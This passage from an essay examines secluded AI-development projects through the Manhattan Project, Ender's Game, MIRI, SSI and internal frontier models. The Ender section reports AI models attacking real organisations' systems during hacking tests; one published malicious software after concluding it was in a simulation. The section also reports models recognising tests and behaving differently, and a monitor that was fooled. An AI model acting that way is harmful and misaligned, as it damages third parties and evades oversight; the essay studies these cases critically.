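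The evidence on Japan is much thinner. Another reader pointed to a documentary on the subject. Wellerstein gathered from it that Japanese intelligence had concluded by 1945 that the Americans weren't enriching uranium, but he wanted to see the original sources.

Groves kept the bomb secret from his wartime enemies for as long as he needed to, partly through luck. The Allies had thoroughly penetrated Germany's spy networks, and the German scientists were so sure they were ahead that they didn't check. They also failed to notice, as Flerov had, that American journals had stopped publishing research on fission. Generals like Groves never expected secrecy to last forever. They wanted it to make a rival's bomb slower and more expensive to build, and that might be enough for an AI project that only needed a year or two without a rival. But a thief who copied the project's model weights wouldn't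 have to build an industrial plant like Hanford, which made plutonium for the bomb.

### The race with Germany

In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote a memorandum telling the British government that an atomic bomb was possible. They thought it might be unsuitable for Britain to use, because it would probably kill large numbers of civilians. But they argued that Germany might be building one, and that the only effective reply would be to threaten Germany with the same weapon. *Why would anyone build it?* (Tallarita, 2026) quotes the memorandum as an early example of scientists building something terrible because an enemy might build it first.

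American fears were at their worst in mid-1942. The physicist Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015) shows in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?* that Compton had no intelligence about the Germans' work and assumed that they were as clever as his own team and had started earlier. He also wanted more support for his own project, and the fear helped him get it.

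That same month, June 1942, Germany was deciding against a full bomb programme. Its officials expected a bomb to take three or four years, too late for the war, and they needed the materials and workers elsewhere. When the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked Heisenberg what resources he wanted, Heisenberg named a very small sum. By the end of the year the Germans had judged a bomb unlikely to succeed, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, and they kept only a modest research effort on reactors. The US Army didn't take over the American work until August 1942, so the United States spent nearly all the money after its main rival had dropped out.

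The Allies found this out slowly. British intelligence had a spy in German scientific publishing and could easily follow Heisenberg's movements. By the end of 1943 the British had concluded that the German work was going nowhere, and they told the Americans. Groves replied in January 1944 that the evidence was only negative, and that he couldn't accept the conclusion as final until somebody could explain away reports that Germany had enough raw material. In February the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with Germany. By June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November Samuel Goudsmit, the chief scientist of a mission that followed Allied troops to search German laboratories, found that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't have one soon. Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the spring of 1945, when the Allies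 seized the remaining German scientists and materials.

Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) argues that the British could have settled in the summer of 1942 whether Germany had a serious bomb programme. They knew that heavy water from a Norwegian plant was going to only two addresses, a physics institute and a quinine factory, which suggested laboratory experiments. This clue is interesting but not conclusive, because a serious programme would also have begun in a laboratory, and the British couldn't tell from the shipments what Germany would do next.

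Americans made a similar mistake in the late 1950s. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, read secret forecasts that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. He worked 70-hour weeks on how to deter such an attack. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, when the United States had about 40. Ellsberg later compared himself with Leo Szilárd, the physicist who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for years because he feared what it could do. In 1939 Szilárd helped write Albert Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt about a German bomb. Both men hated nuclear weapons but helped build up the American arsenal because they believed a dictatorship was ahead.

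The two errors had different causes. Szilárd had almost no information about Germany, while Ellsberg had a great deal about the Soviet Union and trusted it partly because it was secret. Secrecy then slowed the correction of Ellsberg's error, since the government classified the new estimate above top secret. In an AI project, the people who know most about a rival may likewise be unable to tell the engineers racing against it. The separation of analysts from builders that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes might have protected the Americans from Compton's kind of reasoning, but it wouldn't have helped Ellsberg, whose forecasts came from intelligence agencies.

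The fear of Germany was still reasonable at the start. German chemists had discovered fission, Heisenberg was one of the best physicists in the world, and the two countries made similar progress until 1942. Even in 1944, an official who gave a German bomb only a 5 per cent chance could have thought an American bomb worth having to deter Hitler. That fear justifies starting the project and perhaps continuing it until Germany surrendered on 7 May 1945. It doesn't explain the next three months, when the project tested its first bomb and the air force dropped two on Japan, which nobody seriously expected to build one.

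### Could a test ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could set off nuclear reactions in the air. The main worry was nitrogen. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) explains that two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse into magnesium and a helium nucleus, releasing 17.7 million electronvolts of energy. If that energy made neighbouring nuclei fuse in turn, the reaction might spread around the world.

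A nuclear fire of this kind can spread only if it produces heat faster than it loses heat. Hans Bethe, who later led the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos, quickly judged such a fire extremely unlikely. Further calculations showed that very hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it. The physicists accepted this margin of safety and went ahead with the test.

Manhattan Project scientists asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and correctly concluded that it would not. But they also wanted to run the test, and nobody outside the secret project could check their calculations or object to the risk. Teller and two colleagues finished a formal report on the problem only in August 1946, a year after Hiroshima. They still thought more work was highly desirable because the argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis.

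American bomb designers got a later calculation badly wrong. In 1954 they expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15. More than a thousand people suffered serious radiation exposure, according to *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026). The designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing, but it produced a lot of extra fuel. They understood the laws of physics, as in the ignition calculation, but had missed a reaction. The speaker in *Superintelligence* contrasts the simple, well-understood laws behind the ignition calculation with the uncertainty about AI. A safety team in a secluded AI centre would have to judge its system without comparable laws, so it would need outsiders even more to spot what it had missed.

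### Why so few people left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, had joined the project to deter Hitler. In March 1944 he heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing much of the fighting against Germany. Rotblat admits in *Rotblat Account* that he no longer remembered the exact words but was sure of their meaning. When it became clear late that year that Germany had given up its bomb project, he asked to leave. According to Holdren's *Retrospective*, he was the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds.

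The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat easily disproved it, because the agents had invented conversations and given dates for them. The chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed that he would say he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his colleagues couldn't learn from his example.

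Hastings-Woodhouse would back up her dissent process with legal protection for staff who reasonably believe that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. Rotblat would have needed broader protection, because he could report only that the project had lost its original purpose, not that there had been an accident.

Rotblat learned other scientists' reasons for staying from conversations before and after he left. Many were curious and wanted to see whether the bomb would work before they discussed its use. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide. Rotblat had doubted the German threat for some time, but stayed because he couldn't rule out that the Germans had found a shortcut, as he recalls in *Joseph Rotblat*.

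Tallarita looked to Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb to understand why people who think superintelligence might destroy civilisation keep building it. One reason he found was a belief that discovery is inevitable. James Chadwick, who later led the British team at Los Alamos, realised in 1941 that some country would build a bomb, and began taking sleeping pills, which he still took every night 28 years later. Another reason was that people can accept a danger in theory without feeling that it will happen. Tallarita recognises this in himself, because he has warned his friends about superintelligence for years but says the danger hasn't meaningfully changed his own life.

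These parallels are plausible, and the wartime record strengthens one of them. Many scientists said they were working on the bomb because of Germany. When that reason disappeared, almost all of them stayed, so their other reasons must have been enough. An AI developer that says it builds dangerous systems only because a rival would do so might also carry on after the rival had stopped. The argument from inevitability is weaker, because Germany, one of the four countries that Holloway says made decisions about a bomb during the war, decided against building one.

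### The scientists and the decision to use the bomb

In June 1945 a committee of scientists at the Chicago laboratory, led by the Nobel laureate James Franck, sent Stimson the Franck Report. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control, and suggested demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. The government put the question to four scientific advisers, including Oppenheimer and Compton, who said they could see no acceptable alternative to direct military use. The scientists disagreed among themselves, so this was not simply a case of politicians overruling them.

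The following month Szilárd and about 70 colleagues signed a petition to President Truman. They asked him not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and to consider his moral responsibility even then. Szilárd sent the petition through official channels, where the army held it up, and Truman apparently never saw it. Most of the project's workers couldn't form an opinion on using the bomb, because compartmentalisation kept them from knowing what they were making.

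The physicist Niels Bohr wanted the Americans to tell Stalin about the bomb before using it. He hoped both sides would then treat it as a common danger. An official committee eventually recommended something similar, but at the Potsdam conference in July, Truman told Stalin only about a weapon of unusual destructive force. Holloway once agreed with Bohr but now thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway, though a more open statement might have made relations a little less hostile.

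In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan to control nuclear work, based on a report that Oppenheimer had helped draft. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage, from uranium mines to reactors, and no country could veto punishment for cheating. The authority would have been a nuclear counterpart to the single international AI centre that Hausenloy and colleagues propose. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the existing bombs destroyed first and would not accept the loss of its veto. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

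Each side asked the other to take the first risk. The Americans would have kept their monopoly during the transition, while the Soviets, who were secretly building their own bomb, would have had to open their country to inspectors. According to Holloway, Moscow and Washington held no serious talks about the bomb between Hiroshima and the start of these negotiations. Given Stalin's aims, a more generous American offer might also have failed. But starting talks after the United States had built the bomb was poor timing, and a government that built superintelligence before negotiating would put its rivals in a similar position.

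The scientists had more influence later. Rotblat helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where researchers from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament from 1957. Their contacts contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, and he and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. *Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb* points out that only nine countries have nuclear weapons and that nobody has used one in war since 1945, neither of which was inevitable. Deterrence and luck also deserve some of the credit. The scientists did this work in public, after the secret project had finished, and the first test ban came 18 years after Hiroshima. People who expect an intelligence explosion to last a year or two can't rely on having that long.

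## Ender's Game as an analogy

Like the Manhattan Project, the military command in Orson Scott Card's *Ender's Game* hides from people what their work is for. The analogy with AI has no standard version. Writers who use it mostly refer to the scene in which a battle that looks like a simulation turns out to be real. The plot could also be compared with a secluded project's hopes for rare talent, its secrecy towards its own staff and its fear of rivals, but those writers don't make these comparisons.

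### The story

Humanity has narrowly survived two invasions by an insect-like species and expects a third. Its International Fleet takes gifted children from their families and trains them in an orbiting school, where they fight mock battles in zero gravity. Andrew "Ender" Wiggin is the best of them. His teachers deliberately isolate him and hide from him that two boys died after he fought them.

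At ten, Ender moves to a command school, where he directs fleets in what he believes is a simulator. In his final examination, an enormous enemy fleet surrounds a planet. He is exhausted and wants to get out, so he fires his most powerful weapon at the planet itself. He believes this is against the rules and hopes his teachers will judge him unfit to command. The planet breaks apart and the officers behind him cheer. They then tell him that his orders have been going to real ships and that he has wiped out the enemy.

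The officers wanted a commander with enough empathy to understand how the enemy thought, but they believed such a person would never knowingly destroy that enemy. Ender later finds one surviving queen, who can communicate with him by thought. Her species hadn't recognised humans as thinking beings because humans have no shared mind. The species had since realised its mistake and did not mean to attack again.

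### Prodigies and team size

Ender's teachers can identify the best commander because the children fight many battles with clear winners. Nobody can hold a contest in aligning superintelligence, so a project that wants prodigies has to rely on a substitute, such as the mathematics olympiads Yudkowsky hoped to recruit from.

*Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, a 2013 LessWrong post, argues that people exaggerate what a few brilliant individuals can do. In fiction, one clever character often does all the science. The philosopher Saul Kripke said he often met people who thought Einstein had invented the atomic bomb. Scientists have increasingly shared Nobel Prizes since 1901, and single-author papers have become rare.

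The post quotes Yudkowsky's opposite view. He thought science had advanced no faster between 1970 and 2010 than in the 40 years before, despite many more scientists, and he concluded that an extra decade was worth far more than extra people. He wanted to find bright enough researchers and let them work without having to show progress every two years. The post agrees that doubling the number of researchers rarely doubles the speed, but suggests the problems have also become harder.

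Whether a small, talented team could keep up with a large company depends largely on how quickly the returns to adding researchers diminish. If the speed of research grows with the square root of the number of researchers, a company with 1,000 researchers works ten times as fast as an equally able team of ten. The small team could hardly make up that difference through talent, but it might if the company were only 60 per cent faster. Neither side of the discussion had a measurement that could settle how quickly the returns diminish.

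MIRI's Muehlhauser replied that the easiest path to AGI was probably to "throw a ton of bodies and computing power at the problem". He hoped a small group could get ahead through philosophical insight instead, because he thought that skill was rare and large employers weren't looking for it. His example of what a brilliant young person could contribute was Paul Christiano, an olympiad silver medallist who had co-written a paper on quantum money before he was 20. Christiano's later career is better evidence for recruiting prodigies than for secluding them. In 2017 he was the lead author of a paper on training AI systems from human preferences, an approach that developers later used for most leading language models, but he wrote it with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Legg, and they published it.

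The record at Los Alamos is similarly mixed. John von Neumann, a former child prodigy, suggested a faster implosion, but a large staff had to make it work. Theodore Hall, the laboratory's youngest scientist, gave its secrets to the Soviet Union. Even Ender doesn't win alone. His friends command squadrons under him, and other people built the fleet.

### Workers who are never asked

The army used compartmentalisation mainly to keep secrets from the enemy, though it also left workers with no chance to refuse. In the novel, the deception is mainly meant to keep Ender from refusing.

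An AI project could easily move from one to the other. Suppose engineers improve a model's ability to find flaws in software because their managers say it will protect hospitals and power stations. Another team, which they never meet, uses the model to sabotage a rival laboratory. Hastings-Woodhouse's dissent process wouldn't help the engineers, because they wouldn't know there was anything to object to.

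The project's leaders would find it harder to hide what kind of system the engineers were building. Engineers who train and test a general AI model see what it can do, whereas a machine operator at Oak Ridge could watch dials all day without learning about uranium. The leaders could more easily hide how they used the finished system. Ender is deceived in this second way, since he knows how to destroy a fleet but doesn't know that he is actually doing it.

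### An AI in Ender's place

Developers can't safely give a model a real opportunity to do something terrible, so they stage one and assume that the model would act the same way in reality. If the model recognises the test, it may behave better, and the developers miss the danger. If it mistakes reality for a test, it may do harm that it would have refused to do knowingly.

Models were already recognising many tests in 2025. Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from ordinary use, and the models could often tell which were which (The Decoder). During a somewhat clumsy test of whether Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would flatter a user's political opinions, the model replied that it would prefer honesty about what was happening (Fortune, 2025).

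Recognising a test can affect a model's behaviour even when the model doesn't mention the test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes how researchers found and suppressed patterns inside the model that became active in artificial-looking scenarios. The model then mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so its good test results weren't due only to recognising the tests. For later case studies, Anthropic chose transcripts in which the model didn't mention being in a test, but the model may still have recognised one.

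Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes events that more closely parallel Ender's own mistake. Three of the company's models broke into the real computer systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with the firm that built the tests. Anthropic's staff therefore also thought the targets were simulated, whereas the officers in the novel know that Ender's battles are real. One blogger who linked to the account wondered whether this was an Ender's Game moment for the AI.

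The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. It had noted in its written reasoning that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. An unreleased research model stopped once it decided that its target was real.

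Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, but by September, when it had found a fourth, it took a harsher view. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript and changed the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but had little effect on what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that saw the same computer outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to judge them real. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most of its reruns.

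The comparison with Ender therefore makes Mythos 5 look less at fault than it was. Ender's teachers controlled nearly everything he saw, while Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence and interpreted that evidence in a way that let it finish the task. The same reasoning would also have fooled one of Anthropic's newer automated monitors, which accepted that the environment was simulated and so found no real harm.

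Anthropic then built a simulated copy of the situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in it about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. These figures are hard to interpret because the newer models first stated, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

Britain's AI Security Institute also had an incident, in which a Mythos agent tried to get a real software maintainer to accept its code. The maintainer refused. According to Scientific American, the institute found 19 actions outside the scope of its tests, in 10 of 122 runs. The institute could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

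More testing can make this problem worse. Suppose developers stage 999 fake opportunities to take over a network for every real one, and a model can't tell them apart. It would correctly give each opportunity a one in a thousand chance of being real. If it is careless whenever a situation is probably fake, it will also be careless in the real one. A safer model would treat every target as real until it had strong evidence otherwise, as people learn to treat every gun as loaded. But it would also refuse some legitimate exercises, which would make its abilities harder to measure.

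Some AI researchers have suggested using the confusion deliberately. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a plan to train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this until it can never be sure it has reached the real world. The AI might then not dare to seize power, in case its makers were still watching. Yudkowsky and Soares think the plan would probably fail, because today's models already recognise many tests and there are many ways to notice a simulation. The incidents of 2026 suggest another problem, which is that an AI may care less about damaging its surroundings if it thinks they are fake, much as Ender fires at the planet because he thinks the battle is an examination.

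### Ender's Foundry

The American military has a programme called Ender's Foundry, which Secretary of War Pete Hegseth created in a memo on AI strategy dated 9 January (Department of War, 2026). It is one of seven "Pace-Setting Projects" and is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation and link it more closely with development and military operations. The memo called for a first demonstration within six months. There seems to be no public account of whether the programme met that deadline.

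RealClearPolicy's *AI in an Age of Humanity* (2026) introduces the programme by retelling the novel's deception. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Ready to Get Rich off Trump’s Defense Department* uses the novel more loosely, describing a defence AI fair as a hidden race to turn the military into *Ender's Game*. The memo doesn't explain the name or suggest that soldiers would fight real battles that they believed were simulated.

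Ender's Foundry isn't a secluded project to build superintelligence either. Hegseth prefers competition between small teams to central planning and wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. The department's press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, names Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok among the models for its staff.

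Other parts of the memo fit the analogy better. Hegseth wants contracts to permit "any lawful use", which would leave the companies little say over what the military does with their models. He also writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." If the department ever lets the same AI agents practise in a simulator and direct real operations, the agents will need a reliable way to tell the two apart, and Anthropic's experience suggests that a sentence in their instructions isn't enough.

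### An enemy that had stopped

The humans in the novel attack because they can't communicate with an enemy that has nearly destroyed them twice. Someone who saw even a 10 per cent chance of a third invasion, and expected to lose it, would have a strong reason to strike first. The enemy's silence is consistent with both peace and preparation for another attack, so the humans could wait for decades without becoming any less afraid. Groves had a similar difficulty with the negative evidence about a German bomb.

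A team planning a pivotal act could make this mistake about another AI developer. It might disable a competitor's computers to prevent an unsafe superintelligence, then learn that the competitor had already paused. The team would have less excuse than Card's generals, because human rivals can talk to each other and exchange inspectors. A secluded project gives up some of that contact, and its silence may frighten rivals, who could misjudge it as the aliens misjudged the humans.

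However, humanity in the novel is safe from the aliens if they don't want another war, whereas an AI developer that wants no harm to anyone can still build a system it can't control. Someone who favours a pivotal act could therefore know that a rival developer was peaceful and still want to stop it.

### What a novel can contribute

The plot depends on a perfect deception, and the writer John Kessel complained that it lets Ender destroy his enemies and remain morally clean. The novel can make a possible failure easy to imagine, but it doesn't show how often real projects would deceive their staff or misjudge their rivals. For example, someone who remembered the novel might have suggested testing AI models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, which Anthropic acknowledged it had never done.

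The novel also describes how such a failure could feel to the person responsible. Ender thinks his last battle is one more unfair test at the end of a long course, and he mainly wants it to be over. The staff of a secluded laboratory might likewise start a disastrous training run on an ordinary working day, after dozens of similar runs that went well. To estimate how likely that is, they would need records of real projects and their near misses.

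## What secretive AI laboratories have done so far

At least two small organisations have tried to make superintelligence safe by working mostly in private. MIRI stopped publishing most of its research in 2018, and Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) published no research in its first two years. The biggest AI companies are also partly secretive, because they sell some models but keep stronger ones to themselves.

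These few cases are a biased sample because they exclude any project that successfully hid its existence. A list of the world's weapons projects compiled from public sources in 1944 would have missed the most important one, the Manhattan Project.

### MIRI's private research

In 2017 MIRI started looking for a way to build AI whose reasoning people could follow. It wanted the method to work as broadly as gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting a huge number of values to reduce their errors. Developers can use gradient descent without understanding the resulting network. Soares (2018) explained in *2018 Update* why MIRI would keep most of its results private unless it saw a specific reason to release one.

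One reason for the secrecy was speed. Explaining half-finished ideas takes time, and Soares didn't think many people would use them. Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations. Soares thought MIRI's research was still at the notebook stage.

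Soares also worried that MIRI's insights might help careless developers. Some discoveries make calculations more reliable but no faster. Interval arithmetic, for example, tracks the highest and lowest values a result could have instead of a single rounded number. If MIRI's insights were like that, it should share them widely. But they might be more like probability theory, which was central to discovering the methods that recognise pictures of cats, even though it can't do this on its own. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind of insight MIRI would have, so he preferred to wait.

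MIRI's researchers had also been avoiding some ideas, because pursuing them would require working out whether they were dangerous. They said they could think more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room. This is evidence about how the work felt, but not about whether the ideas were good.

Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit and raise money, and to give outside researchers less chance to build on its results or point out its mistakes. On balance, he still expected the research to go significantly faster.

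Two years later, Soares concluded that the project had "largely failed". According to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares didn't know whether MIRI had carried out the plan badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Some researchers left, while others tried to rescue parts of the work.

He didn't list secrecy as a possible cause of the failure, and MIRI's earlier public research hadn't solved alignment either, so it would be unfair to blame the policy. But secrecy makes the failure less useful to everyone else. MIRI doesn't seem to have published a full account of what it tried, so another team could spend three years on the same idea without knowing that it had already failed.

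The feared shortage of money didn't come at first. MIRI (2025) puts its 2020 spending at about $7.7 million, its highest in any year from 2019 to 2024. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, gave it $4.38 million that year. Recruitment was slower. In *2018 in Review* (2019), MIRI counted three new research staff since its 2017 fundraiser and expected six to eight by the end of 2019.

MIRI's experience is mildly encouraging evidence that an isolated group can admit it is wrong. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many of its researchers lived and worked together in fairly rural areas. MIRI reported that they got feedback sooner and changed direction more often, and the biggest change was to stop focusing on the 2017 project. Admitting a mistake was probably easier because MIRI had no product to sell and no investors.

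MIRI has since turned to public advocacy. Bourgon (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, wrote that it did so because its leaders had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because the public and politicians had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than the leaders had expected. One staff member dissented, arguing that in the longer run MIRI was better at research than at campaigning. A reader predicted that MIRI would fail to influence politics but would discourage people from doing technical research.

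Working in public didn't make it easy to raise money. MIRI aimed for $6 million in its 2025 fundraiser and got $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that two gifts then more than covered the shortfall, $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was also Open Philanthropy's main funder, so MIRI relied heavily on the same fortune for its private research and its public campaign. A non-profit that keeps its work secret can survive if a few rich donors trust it, but it has few other sources of money if those donors change their minds.

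### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. They wanted investors to fund years of research while the company sold nothing, so that it could "scale in peace". In September 2024, with about ten employees, SSI raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion. The next year it raised $2 billion more at a valuation of $32 billion, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) put the total raised by July 2026 at more than $7 billion.

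SSI had just over 50 employees in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv by August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Investors therefore valued it at roughly $600 million per employee. For most of SSI's first two years, its website consisted of a short mission statement and an invitation to apply for jobs.

SSI still attracted interest from other companies. Gross, then its chief executive, left for Meta in mid-2025, and SSI reportedly turned down Meta's offer to buy it. Sutskever also became less sure about releasing nothing before superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had come to place more importance on releasing AI gradually, partly because people find it hard to imagine very powerful AI until they see it.

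On 27 July 2026 SSI announced a "substantial" investment from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. SSI said it would use the money to get ten times as much computing power within 12 months because its research was now "worth scaling" (Dina 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Levy wrote that deep learning happens when "a small, cracked team operates a big computer", where "cracked" is slang for extremely skilled. This version of the small-team plan is more realistic than Yudkowsky's because it includes the need for a lot of computing power.

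Nvidia said it had invested after getting rare access to SSI's secret research, and that SSI had passed several significant milestones. An investor putting in billions of dollars has good reason to check carefully. But Nvidia also sells the chips SSI will use, and it presumably cares most about whether the research will make AI more capable. People outside the two companies can't tell how much of the progress relates to safety.

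A month later, rumours spread that SSI was about to release its first model.

| Claim | Who made it | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia invested, and SSI plans to multiply its computing power by ten | SSI and Nvidia | The investment is confirmed, the increase is a forecast |
| The investment was about $5 billion | Globes | Neither company disclosed the sum |
| SSI would release a model in August | Gavin Baker, whose fund invested in SSI | No public release seems to have followed |
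| An unnamed new model would be the most important release of the year | Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, another SSI investor | He didn't say whose model it was |
| SSI's model keeps learning by changing its own weights as it reads | Unnamed experts in Globes | Unverified |

By early December 2026 SSI still didn't appear to have released anything. Outsiders can't tell from this whether the rumours were false, the model disappointed its makers, or SSI kept its promise to investors and withheld a model it thought too dangerous to release.

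The last claim in the table would matter for safety if it were true. Developers normally test a model and then release it with fixed weights. If the weights change while people use the model, it could pass every test and later behave differently. Globes cites experts who think SSI has found a way to stop these changes from weakening the model's safety training, but the experts don't appear to have seen the method.

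Globes also wrote, without naming a source, that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. This is easy to believe. Even with another $5 billion from Nvidia, SSI would have raised only a little over 1 per cent of the amount Anthropic has committed to future spending. If SSI needs computing power on a similar scale, it will have to raise much more money, and investors will want to know when they can expect some of it back. MIRI, by contrast, owed nobody a financial return when it dropped its main project after three years.

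### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

OpenAI doesn't seem to have ever used the clause, and it still competes with all its main rivals. This isn't clearly a broken promise, because OpenAI never said who would judge whether a rival qualified. It can say that a rival isn't close enough to AGI, isn't careful enough, or isn't ahead of OpenAI. The leading companies are usually only a few months apart, so if a rival had a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years, OpenAI would probably have much the same chance.

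Secrecy makes such a promise harder to keep. If SSI solved alignment and came close to AGI, OpenAI might not find out in time to help. OpenAI also wrote in the charter that it expected to publish less of its research because of safety and security concerns, so a rival that had made the same promise would have trouble judging OpenAI.

OpenAI was a non-profit when it wrote the charter. It has since taken many billions of dollars from investors, who could lose much of that money if it handed its work to a competitor. A clause that could bring about a merger would need an outside judge and a way to compensate the shareholders of the company that stopped competing.

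### Stronger models inside the companies

Large AI companies have begun to resemble secluded projects without anyone planning it. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told her that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the strongest can be safely released. Some of these models have been hard to contain or control even in internal tests.

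*Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the options that staff are debating. The companies could keep future frontier models for internal use, sell narrower products to a limited number of customers, or stop training more powerful models. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

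Anthropic is right about this, because a model that can break out of a test environment can do so whether or not it has customers. Anthropic's models were being tested, not used by customers, when they broke into the three organisations. A company that kept its best model internal would probably also use it for AI research. Its private models might then improve quickly while its public products improved slowly, and governments and rivals would not know how far ahead it was.

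A company that keeps a model internal also loses the sales that would have paid for it. Anthropic or OpenAI could keep selling its older models for a while, but it would lose customers if a competitor released something better. A company that holds a model back for safety therefore depends on its rivals to do the same, or on a government to make them. SSI doesn't have this problem yet because it has no customers.

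Mills's sources are anonymous, and two dozen people out of thousands can't show how common their view is. People who work on a model may also exaggerate its power out of fear or pride. But similar accounts came from two competing companies, and Anthropic had reasons not to alarm investors days after selling shares to the public.

### Evaluators with a desk inside

Both companies have recently given some outsiders more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

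In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

If the access is as broad as it sounds, evaluators can learn a lot that a company's own reports leave out. They can ask staff about tests that went badly and find out how much stronger the internal models are than the released ones. Soares worried that secrecy would deprive MIRI of outside criticism, but these evaluators can criticise a project without making its research public. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a government centre relies mainly on internal auditors, who work for the project they check. Adding evaluators whom the project doesn't pay would be useful.

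A group with a limited scope could still miss important problems. If a company asks it to study whether one model's written reasoning is honest, it may never hear that a different model attacked a real network. Redactions could also remove the most useful part of a report. The public might learn that a model had escaped from 3 per cent of its tests but not how, and other developers couldn't then check their own models for the same weakness. If publication were delayed by three months, the company might already have replaced the model before anybody read about it.

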